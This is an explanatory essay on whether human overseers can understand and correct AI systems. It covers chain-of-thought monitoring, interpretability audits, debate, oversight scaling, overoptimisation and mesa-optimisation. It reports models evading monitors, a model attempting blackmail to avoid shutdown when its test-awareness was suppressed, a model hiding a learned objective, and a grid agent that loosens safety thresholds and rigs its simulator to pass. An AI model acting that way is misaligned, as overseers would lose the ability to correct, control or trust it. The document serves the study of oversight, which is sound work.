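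Google DeepMind, where Shah works, has a working version of his ideal, called amplified oversight. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes this as using AI to help people evaluate AI, for example through AI critics or debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), whose lead author is Shah, makes clearer what these people would need to find out. It counts an AI's behaviour as misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, so it must be present in the AI or its training. For example, part of a loan-assessment system might mark applicants down for belonging to a minority. This counts as an intrinsic reason even if the system cannot put it into words, as long as researchers could train a probe (a simple program that reads facts off a network's internal numbers)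 to detect it. But if an AI jokes about death to a user at a funeral that nobody has told it about, the harm has an extrinsic reason.

An overseer who knew all the intrinsic reasons for an AI's outputs would catch every misaligned output, provided she could recognise a bad reason. She could ignore much of what the AI knows, as Christiano's informed overseer could, but she would also need to know some things about the AI that it can't tell her.

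### What a model writes while it reasons

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This text may leave out some of the model's thinking. The network runs through many layers of arithmetic to produce each word but outputs only the word, so anything it can work out within those layers need not appear in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 without writing the calculation down. The copied sentence showed no sign of the calculation, but the researchers could read "nine" in the network's middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

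Training isn't designed to produce a complete record either. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that training effectively searches for the chains of thought that best help the model reach a highly rewarded answer. This encourages the model to write down steps it cannot do silently, but not to mention a decisive consideration that needed no working out.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, including Shah, tried to measure how much a chain of thought reveals. They had a language model score chains of thought for legibility, which is whether a human can follow them, and for coverage, which is whether they contain all the reasoning a human would need to produce the same answer. Several leading models scored high on difficult benchmarks. But high coverage means only that a human could get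 from the text to the answer, not that the model did. A student who copies an answer and then writes out a correct derivation would get full marks on both. Emmons and colleagues also warn that their method is no substitute for testing models that deliberately evade a monitor.

A chain of thought is faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. One way to test this is to look for contradictions. If a model says that one river is longer than another, then says it is shorter when someone reverses the question, and gives a plausible argument each time, those arguments probably didn't produce the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planted hints. Models trained to reason did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another test,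 in which researchers cut a chain short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably not relying on that chain.

An overseer may not need a model's reasoning to be completely faithful. OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues behind OpenAI's post, describes 13 evaluations with 24 environments. In some, the researchers change the task, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the answer changed. OpenAI credits this design partly to 2025 work by Chen and colleagues. In others, human experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the researchers directly measure a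 property such as whether a piece of code cheats, and the monitor has to predict the result.

OpenAI plots a score called g-mean², which multiplies the share of guilty cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of guilty cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25.

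In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. On Scruples, a test of whether reasoning about flattering the user is visible, monitorability was very low. OpenAI also found that asking a follow-up question, such as whether the model had done anything "sketchy", helped the monitor. Most of that benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying, not the reply itself, so asking an AI what it did is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning.

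OpenAI checked two of its large training runs and found no meaningful decline in monitorability, but cautioned that larger runs might cause one. Less than nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that monitorability had decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes escaped detection in adversarial tests.

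According to the overview, these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. But the model's system card, which *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes at length, also reports a decline in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling it "a substantial decrease". OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than its predecessor. If both findings hold, an overseer would have a model that misbehaves less often but is harder to catch when it does. The evidence for the decline should get easier to check, because OpenAI has published data and code for its evaluations and added results for several older models.

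Companies' design choices could further reduce how much of an AI's reasoning overseers can see. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, an architecture that runs the same layers several times and so does more computation between words. The safety experts Fortune quoted worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until no human could read the reasoning at all. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already warned that a model which passes numbers instead of words from one step to the next limits what people can see, even if nothing in its training rewards concealment.

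### What auditors can read inside the network

OpenAI drew the lesson that overseers need ways of auditing a model beyond its chain of thought. The obvious place to look is in its activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer for each word. Gurnee and colleagues invented a method for translating them, the Jacobian lens. They ask how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model goes on to produce, and average the answer over a thousand prompts:

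J_ℓ = 𝔼[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ for word t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer for the same word or a later one. Multiplying h_ℓ,t by J_ℓ, and then applying the step the model uses to choose words, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that these activations tend to make the model produce, at that point or later in the text.

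When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" scored high on the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". They then swapped the part of the activations that stood for soccer with the part that stands for rugby, and the model answered "Rugby". The answer therefore depended on the part of the activations they had identified with the lens.

Typically, about 25 of these word patterns are active at once, and this readable part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. It matters more to the model's computation than its share of the variance suggests. Within the activations that represent a particular concept, the readable part typically makes up 6–7% of the variance. Swapping only that part put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping everything else did so in 5%.

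Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the readable part to test what the model could do without it. Performance on reasoning that takes several silent steps fell almost to zero. Performance on maths dropped much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then stored what the network would otherwise have had to store internally. Performance barely dropped on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text is positive or negative.

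This last result is a problem for an overseer who wants to know all the intrinsic reasons, because the loan system's bias against minorities may be the sort of quick classification that works without the readable part. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that well-practised misbehaviour might not pass through the readable part either.

When the lens works, it can reveal things that a model's behaviour does not. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threatening", along with "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but when the researchers suppressed the words about the scenario being artificial, it did so in 13 of 180. An overseer who watched only the model's actions in the unaltered runs would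 have seen no blackmail, without knowing that this depended partly on the model recognising a test. Reading the chain of thought would have given the overseer a better chance of finding out, since the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of those runs.

The word "fake" also shows how far such a readout is from an explanation. In the blackmail test, it referred to the scenario. In another audit, it referred to search results that the auditor had made up. In a third, it referred to a bug that a model was about to invent after failing to find one in some code. The researchers could tell these apart because they had read the transcripts. An overseer can learn from the lens what a model is occupied with, but not what the model believes about it, so it would be hard to tell from such a list whether the diamond is still in the vault.

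It is fairer to test an auditor on a problem that somebody else has hidden. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to cater to these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The researchers then had teams look for the hidden objective, some by conversing with the model (black-box access) and others with access to its internals (white-box access). When Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to this model, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared even on unrelated prompts, such as simple multiplication. They never appeared in a version without the hidden objective. This is impressive, but Gurnee and colleagues already knew which two words to look for.

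*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing on a larger scale. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, which an AI investigator tries to identify with the tools it is given. The investigator did best with tools that help it question the model from outside, not with those that look inside the network. One reason may be what is called a "tool-to-agent gap" in the paper: a tool suggests the right explanation, but the investigator doesn't make good use of it. An overseer can also have a correct clue and fail to understand it, so better tools alone won't produce the overseer Shah imagines.

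### Judges who have help

An overseer who cannot read the AI herself can have other AIs debate its answers. Khan and colleagues (2024) got an encouraging early result with debaters who had information that the judge lacked. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises that result as showing that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In such experiments, the debaters typically have a text that the judge cannot see. The text is a convenient substitute for superior knowledge, but it makes the task easier because everything the debaters know is already in sentences. When researchers removed this advantage, debate no longer consistently beat a judge who answered the question himself.

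Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, and used no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three short turns. The judges were 507 people and several AI models, mostly weaker than the debaters. Each judge picked a statement before and after the debate. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single AI that argued for one statement. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

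| Judges | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

Debate helped people more than a single adviser, who didn't help them at all, as supporters of debate would predict. The size of the gain is less impressive, because judges could have achieved more than half of it by ignoring their first opinion and tossing a coin, which would have raised their accuracy from 41.3% to about 50%. After the debate, people were still wrong in more than two cases out of five. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carries over to related questions, but with a p-value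 of 1.0, their data give no statistical support for this. AI judges started at around 85%, so they had little room to improve, and Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have got worse.

*AuditBench* found that an investigator may not use a good clue, and judges may similarly fail to use good criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic tasks whose answers a program can check. One AI proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker AI judged. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In two of the model pairings, debate had no effect, and the judge checked far less often once a critic had spoken.

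In the same study, removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference, because a single independent critique provided most of the benefit. This doesn't fit well with the theory of debate, in which further statements allow a weak judge to settle harder questions. Perhaps these tasks were too easy to need rebuttals, or the models don't yet argue well enough to use them.

Some judges may do better when the advisers don't compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from only one pair of advisers. A weak judge may find an agreed answer easier to follow, but agreement also removes the judge's main protection if both advisers make the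 same mistake.

*Human-AI Complementarity* calls the results of amplified oversight so far "promising but mixed". One of its examples is CriticGPT, an AI critic that outperformed individual humans, but a human working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. If this is typical, an assisted overseer's knowledge depends mostly on her assistant, which also needs oversight.

### What happens as the gap widens

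Most of these experiments involve an overseer and an AI that are not very far apart. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens when the gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and a stronger opponent, and gave models Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the guard's rating in a game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the guard wins with probability

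p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A guard rated 400 Elo points below its opponent is expected to win one game in eleven. But a model's rating as a guard can differ from its rating as an opponent, and both can differ from its general ability. A game may favour the guard, for example when checking a solution is easier than finding one.

Engels and colleagues also considered overseeing in steps, where a trusted guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the guard for the next one. Every step has to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the final opponent is 400 points above the first guard in general ability, and ratings in the game rise one for one with general ability. If guards have a 400-point advantage over equally able opponents in the game, a single step succeeds half the time. With two steps, the guard is 200 points ahead in each and wins each with a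 probability of 76%, so both succeed 58% of the time. If guards have no advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%. Overseeing in steps therefore works only when overseeing is easier than getting past the overseer.

They then fitted ratings from matches between real models in four games and calculated how often oversight with the best number of steps would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability. The games were Mafia, a party game where players try to identify a traitor; debate, with the judge as the guard; a game where the guard looked for sabotage in a program; and a role-play where the guard tried to stop an AI from escaping.

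| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Sabotaged program | 10.0% |
| Role-played escape | 9.4% |

Debate's higher success rate is hard to compare with the others, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. In all four, success generally falls further as the gap in ability grows. These estimates are rough because the researchers told the models to act as opponents instead of training them to deceive, tested single steps and calculated the rest, and measured general ability by a public ranking based on people's votes. One encouraging result was that in most of the debate experiments, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

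The guards in these games saw only what their opponents said or did, so the figures describe oversight without the inside information that Shah's overseer has. In OpenAI's study of monitorability, as monitors of its model o4-mini reasoned for longer, those that could read the model's chain of thought improved faster than those that saw only its actions and answers. If this pattern holds for stronger models, inside information and a capable overseer are complements in the sense Shah and Vaniver discussed, meaning that each is worth more when the other is present. An overseer who fell too far behind her AI would then get less and less out of being able to look inside it.

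## Choosing good plans when everything can be inspected

Suppose the overseer can find out everything her AI knows about a plan, which no present method allows. To solve outer alignment, she must still turn that knowledge into a score that rewards what she wants. The AI proposes a plan, she learns what it knows about the plan, and she scores it. She may use the scores only to pick the best of several proposals, which leaves the AI unchanged, or a training algorithm may use them to adjust the AI so that later proposals score higher.

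### Failures that full information removes

Taylor et al. (2016) describe an AI asked to cure Parkinson's disease. It might plan to build huge numbers of robotic laboratories, which would experiment quickly and efficiently but badly damage the biosphere. The designers would like a cure "without doing anything drastic", but naive attempts to write this as a formula usually reward something nobody intended.

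An informed overseer doesn't need the formula, because she learns that the AI expects the damage and gives the plan a low score. She can reject the plagiarised essay and the fake diamond in the same way. Once she knows what the AI knows, her scores no longer favour such actions, provided her judgement has no systematic errors of its own.

An overseer who judges plans as they arrive also doesn't have to foresee every bad one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. The agent is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing. Engineers could forbid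 either trick once they had noticed it, but they could not list every such trick in advance. An overseer who knows what the agent knows doesn't need that list, because she can see the change to the simulator in the plan she is judging.

### Siren worlds

Vaniver based his doubt about outer alignment on an argument that Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, published in 2014. Armstrong imagined an evil superintelligence that can only design future worlds and show them truthfully to human inspectors. If the inspectors approve a world, it becomes real. Their criteria include their values and every clever follow-up question they would think of, but a whole future is far more complicated than any such set of criteria. The AI can therefore design what Armstrong called a siren world, one that looks irresistible wherever they inspect it, and put the suffering everywhere else.

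Armstrong then argued that a siren world could turn up even if no AI designed it. It is already one of the possible futures, so a search through all of them for the one that best passes inspection could find it. Good worlds may seem far more common, since a siren world needs both the suffering and the machinery to conceal it. Armstrong replied that the search could also find a "marketing world", which need not conceal anything evil but in which everything serves to impress the inspector. Its people keep announcing how happy they are in case somebody is watching, so it scores higher than a truly good world, where people don't do that.

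One commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the things people value are closely connected, so it is hard to see how a world could do well on wealth, liberty, education and the satisfaction of well-informed wishes and still be terrible. Armstrong replied with the example of a world full of puppets that no outside observer can distinguish from happy people. Whoever controls the puppets can make them meet any standard of visible happiness more reliably than real people would.

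Unlike Armstrong's inspectors, who look at a world from outside, Shah's overseer knows what the AI knows. An AI that fills a world with puppets knows that they are puppets, so they would not fool her. Full information therefore rules out the siren worlds whose flaw the AI is aware of, provided that the overseer takes the information in.

### Questions nobody asks

Vaniver challenged that proviso with his story of overseers who approve a plan because it looks excellent everywhere they check. Shah expected the overseers to notice if an AI was making its information look more attractive. He asked where the attractive information had come from, and whether the overseers could require due diligence even when it seemed unnecessary.

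Vaniver answered that the information "came from where we decided to look". In his story, people ask whether the AI will cure cancer, hear that it will, and press the button. They don't check, for example, whether they could still build other AIs afterwards to solve their other problems. This can happen without any deception. He expected such omissions by default, like software bugs that nobody has written a test for.

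Training can produce the same result without the AI trying to deceive anyone. If the checklist has a gap, training may give the AI a habit that raises its score because of the gap, even though the AI has never thought about the checklist. An overseer who searches the AI's mind for a plot won't find one. She could often expose the habit by comparing successive versions of the AI and asking why its score went up, but that is one more question she has to think of.

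Due diligence makes the checklist longer, but it is hard to know when it is long enough. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that checking a sample of cases can refute a general claim but cannot certify it, since an exception may be among the cases that weren't checked. A denser sample makes a missed exception less likely but doesn't rule it out. In one of the paper's examples, a security gate that decides which actions an AI agent may take blocked every unauthorised action in its evaluation. The evaluation had not included forged records. When attackers could forge 10% of the confirmation records, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

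Marklund and colleagues give a rough idea of how long a checklist might have to be. They consider a designer whose true wishes r\* influence a very capable AI only through a fixed objective r̂, and they prove that the AI's results can stay above a safety threshold V† only if

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ v), where D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The left side is the number of bits of information the objective contains about the wishes. On the right, v is slightly more than the expected value when a capable AI pursues a goal unrelated to anybody's wishes. The probability p is the highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one exact outcome it tries for. If V† is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the objective needs about 4 billion bits, whereas a page of text holds about 20,000.

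These figures depend on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Human wishes are more regular, and somebody who minds the loss of one forest will probably mind the loss of the next. Marklund and colleagues also analyse a case where outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement may stay just as large, but they still assume that the groups are unrelated. The theorem is a good reason to distrust any objective written in advance, including a checklist. It is a weak objection to an overseer who consults her own wishes about each plan, because she is the source of r\* and doesn't have to compress it into a message. Marklund and colleagues suggest a possible remedy, which is for the AI to keep learning people's preferences as it works.

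An overseer can also ask broad questions, such as "What do you know about this plan that would make me reject it?" This would reveal the damage to the biosphere even if she had never thought about laboratories. How well it works depends on how well the AI understands what she would object to. It also requires an honest answer, which her access to the AI's knowledge should provide.

Vaniver's objection is therefore strongest if the overseer has to request each piece of knowledge, because a due diligence rule then reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If she already knows everything the AI knows, the only siren worlds left are those whose flaw the AI has also missed.

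### One good plan in a million

Even a very small gap in the inspection can be serious if good plans are rare. Suppose that one proposed plan in a million is good, and that the overseer passes every good plan and one bad plan in 10,000. If she inspects a billion plans, she passes 1,000 good ones and about 100,000 bad ones, so only about 1% of the plans she passes are good. In general, if a share g of the proposals is good and she passes a share e of the bad ones, then the share of good plans among those she passes is

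g / (g + (1 − g)e).

For 99% of the plans that pass to be good, the error rate e has to fall by a factor of ten thousand, from one in 10,000 to about one in 100 million. Improving the source of the plans so that half of the proposals are good does more, because 99.99% of the plans that pass are then good even at the original error rate.

Current automatic checkers make far more than one error in 10,000. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of programs that grade AI answers, reports that a language model passed 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In a test with artificially corrupted solutions, a specialised model, AceMath-7B-RM, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The table applies these rates to different sources of proposals.

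| Good proposals | Good among passed: overseer in the example | Good among passed: AceMath-7B-RM | Good among passed: language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.003% | 0.00025% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 23% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.99% | 97% | 71% |

A second inspection helps less if both overseers tend to miss the same things. If two overseers each pass one bad plan in 10,000 and their mistakes are independent, both pass only one in 100 million, which is the rate the example needs. But if the first overseer passed a plan because she didn't think to ask about the biosphere, the second may not think to ask either. Automatic judges tend strongly to make the same mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers*, nine leading models judging the same answers are worth only about two independent votes.

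The error rate also depends on which plans the overseer inspects. A rate of one in 10,000 for ordinary bad plans may not hold for plans that a person or a search selected because they pass. *Checking the Checkers* reports that even trivial answers can pass. When the answer was only a single symbol or a stock phrase for beginning an argument, Llama-3-70B wrongly passed it at an average rate of 80.6%, and GPT-4o at 14.6%.

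Rejection sampling means generating candidates and discarding those that fail inspection, without changing how they are generated. Vaniver thought people might hope to use oversight this way, trading time for understanding, but that it would not work because they would "also [be] optimizing for finding holes" in their own inspection. He wanted people to build an AI that proposes good plans in the first place.

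Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how well rejection sampling works on programming tasks. Models of different strengths wrote at least 200 solutions to each task in the HumanEval benchmark, and a solution was accepted if it passed the benchmark's own tests. Stroebl and colleagues then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the accepted solutions. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that were wrong. More attempts cannot reduce this share, so some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

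More attempts can even make things worse. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a correct solution as a gain and a wrong one that passed as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the compute that attempts use. It was zero when wrong solutions were penalized heavily enough and the model was weak enough. More attempts can hurt because a task that still has no passing solution after many attempts is probably hard, so the solution that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

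Stroebl and colleagues name one important exception, the proof checker. This program verifies a mathematical proof line by line and never passes an invalid one, so people can safely generate proofs until one passes. They are less concerned about checkers that wrongly reject correct answers, since people can generate more. Most tasks have no such checker. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that repeated sampling turns up correct solutions that a model produces 1% of the time or less, but the usual methods of picking them out did poorly.

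How harmful the bad plans are also depends on which AI proposes them. In Marklund and colleagues' grid example, an agent that acts at random probably causes only small hiccups, because it takes skill even to get a change into the software. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a second paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), judges an outcome unrelated to human preferences to be typically far worse than deploying no AI at all. So if the million proposals come from an incompetent AI, most of the hundred or so bad plans that get through will be useless, but if they come from a highly competent AI with some other goal, one of those bad plans could be a disaster.

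None of this refutes Shah's own version of the claim, because he did not describe rejection sampling. His overseers understand the AI and rebuild it to be safe, which would make it a better source of plans. But his conclusion depends heavily on the rebuilding. By the arithmetic, overseers who can only accept or reject plans must carry out a very large number of almost flawless inspections.

### What happens when the search gets harder

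An overseer can rank many plans and take the best, instead of passing or failing each one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this kind of selection in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using reward models, which are networks that imitate human ratings. Because real ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people, trained smaller ones on its comparisons, and had a smaller one choose the best of n answers. As n increased, the smaller model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. They call this overoptimisation, and it also appeared when they trained a system on the smaller model's scores.

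For the best of n answers, they found that true quality follows

R(d) = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from what the system would otherwise produce, R is the gain over an average answer, and the constants α and β depend on the reward model. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks when d is 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. When choosing from 24 million, the formula predicts that the chosen answer will be no better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues tested nothing close to that many, but the formula they derived from searches of up to 1,000 answers successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

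Random errors in the score cannot explain the decline. Suppose that a score is the true quality plus random noise, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average, and one that scores 6 points above is 3 points better, so choosing the higher score still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those from which the reward model learned. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when extra length no longer improves them. A checklist that has worked on ordinary plans can fail in the same way when the search finds extraordinary ones.

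*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. That claim is stronger than the theorem behind it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stricter. It may therefore rise throughout, or fall first and rise later. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example of a harmless error, a score that is always too high by the same amount. Such a score is wrong about every answer but still ranks them perfectly, so no search can exploit it. An error does damage when it favours the kind of answer the search targets.

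A short checklist probably favors plans that neglect whatever it leaves out. If an overseer asks only about curing a disease, a plan that ignores the biosphere can spend everything on laboratories, find the cure sooner and score higher. A harder search will find more extreme plans of this kind. The overseer would be safer if the things she leaves out had nothing to do with the things she asks about, but they usually compete for the same money, land and time.

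Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the damage. Armstrong recommended taking the first acceptable world instead of the best one, or choosing among a limited number. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million futures, which he thought were too few to include a marketing world, provided that none of the options was itself an AI that tries to satisfy the inspectors. Khalaf and colleagues estimate the point at which further selection starts to lower quality, and stop selecting there. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) assumes that unfamiliar answers cause the problem, so it scores candidates pessimistically. In its experiments, quality kept improving as the number of candidates grew, while under ordinary selection it rose and then fell.

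A limited search has its own price, since it also misses the best plans. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some limited amount of optimisation does better than an AI that knows nothing about people's wishes, however little information the objective contains. But the gain may be small. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much can be gained when the score comes from M comparisons between answers. In a simplified model, the gain over an average answer is at most

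σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K limits how far the selection may move the answers, as d² did above; σ is the spread in true quality; and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1 and K is large, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow 5.4σ. So a thousand times as many human judgements raise the maximum gain by less than half, and searching harder without more judgements eventually achieves nothing. Aouad and colleagues found that a law of this form fitted their experiments well, again using a large reward model in place of people.

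All of these results concern a substitute for the judge, trained on a limited number of her opinions. Shah's overseer judges every plan herself, with all the AI's information. If her score is the plan's true value as far as anybody can know it, searching harder only helps, because there is no gap between score and value to exploit. Overoptimisation returns once she delegates the scoring to a reward model or a checklist, as she would have to if a search produced millions of plans.

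### Understanding a program without foreseeing its results

Shah questioned his own story because he wasn't sure that overseers who understand an AI's program could also predict its long-run results. Asking the AI may not help, because it may not be able to predict them either.

Even very simple programs can be hard to predict. Consider a program that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats this with each result. Starting from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. A child can understand the rule completely, but for decades mathematicians could not prove that every starting number leads to 1, although computers had checked every number up to more than 10²⁰.

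People often cite Rice's theorem here, a general result that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that depend on what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever do something harmful. For any program P that has no effect on the outside world, we could write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore tell, for every such P, whether it finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this.

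An overseer may still be able to verify that a particular AI is safe, because the theorem only rules out a method that works on every program. Programmers often prove things about particular programs, especially ones they wrote with a proof in mind. The theorem also applies only to checkers that must always return yes or no. If a checker can also return "unknown", the overseer can avoid approving harmful programs by rejecting everything it fails to verify. She will then reject some harmless programs too, and she will have no useful program to approve if the checker can't verify one.

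Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. A machine with limited memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, so in principle you could find out everything it will do by running it for long enough. But 300 bits of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. In practice, the obstacle is the amount of computation, which someone with unlimited time could overcome.

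Much of the difficulty comes from outside the AI, because the results of its actions also depend on people, weather and markets, and small errors about these can grow. If an overseer's error about some quantity starts at one part in a billion and doubles every day, it will be as large as the quantity itself after 30 days. This problem doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, and an overseer who understood the AI perfectly would still face it.

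These limits matter mainly when an overseer must approve a plan once and for all. If she can inspect the AI again every week, she has to predict only a week ahead, and the same error grows by a factor of 128 instead of a billion. This may be why Shah felt that the overseers would "do fine". He could add that if neither the AI nor the overseer foresees a harm, the AI did not choose it, so such harms should be rarer than those a hostile planner would look for.

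Repeated inspection works only if the overseer can undo what has gone wrong since the last inspection. It would not help with a plan to release a self-replicating organism, because the overseer would have to foresee the consequences before the first step. Ambitious plans also change more of the world, so they can have more consequences that she doesn't foresee. An overseer who knows the limits of her foresight can refuse such plans, but she then loses whatever good they would have done.

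## Whether seeing an AI's motives lets the overseer correct them

Rejecting a dangerous plan doesn't change the AI that proposed it. If the AI wants something its designers don't, it will keep proposing such plans, and the overseer will have to keep catching them. To solve inner alignment, she must change what the AI wants. In Shah's story, she can do this because she understands the system completely and can rebuild it, but his critics doubt that finding a wrong goal would show her how to replace it.

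### A goal that only matched in training

Training rewards any way of producing behaviour that scores well. On difficult tasks, one good way is to plan, by considering several courses of action and picking whichever does best by some criterion. Training is itself a search for a network that does well by a criterion, so one search has produced another. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, calls this mesa-optimisation. Hubinger explained in a 2021 interview on AXRP that they wanted an opposite of "meta-optimisation", because the extra optimisation happens one level below the expected one rather than above it. The network's criterion only has to agree with the training objective on the examples that came up in training.

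Suppose engineers train an AI to deliver parcels quickly in a region where every fast route passes through one large depot. The AI may learn to care about speed, or about getting each parcel through the depot. Either way, it chooses the same routes and earns the same scores. If the depot closes, an AI that cares about speed plans around it, while one that cares about the depot may put all its skill into trying to reopen the depot. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) regards the key problem as an AI whose competence carries over to a new situation but whose goal turns out to be the wrong one.

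Watching the AI behave well for a long time wouldn't settle which goal it has. Hubinger works out a simple case in which a model has behaved acceptably n times in training and has the same chance of failing each time. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is

m / (m + n + 1).

After a million good results, the probability of a failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and about 50% over the next million. Good behaviour in training is therefore reassuring only if people use the model much less than they trained it, a condition Hubinger calls hard to satisfy.

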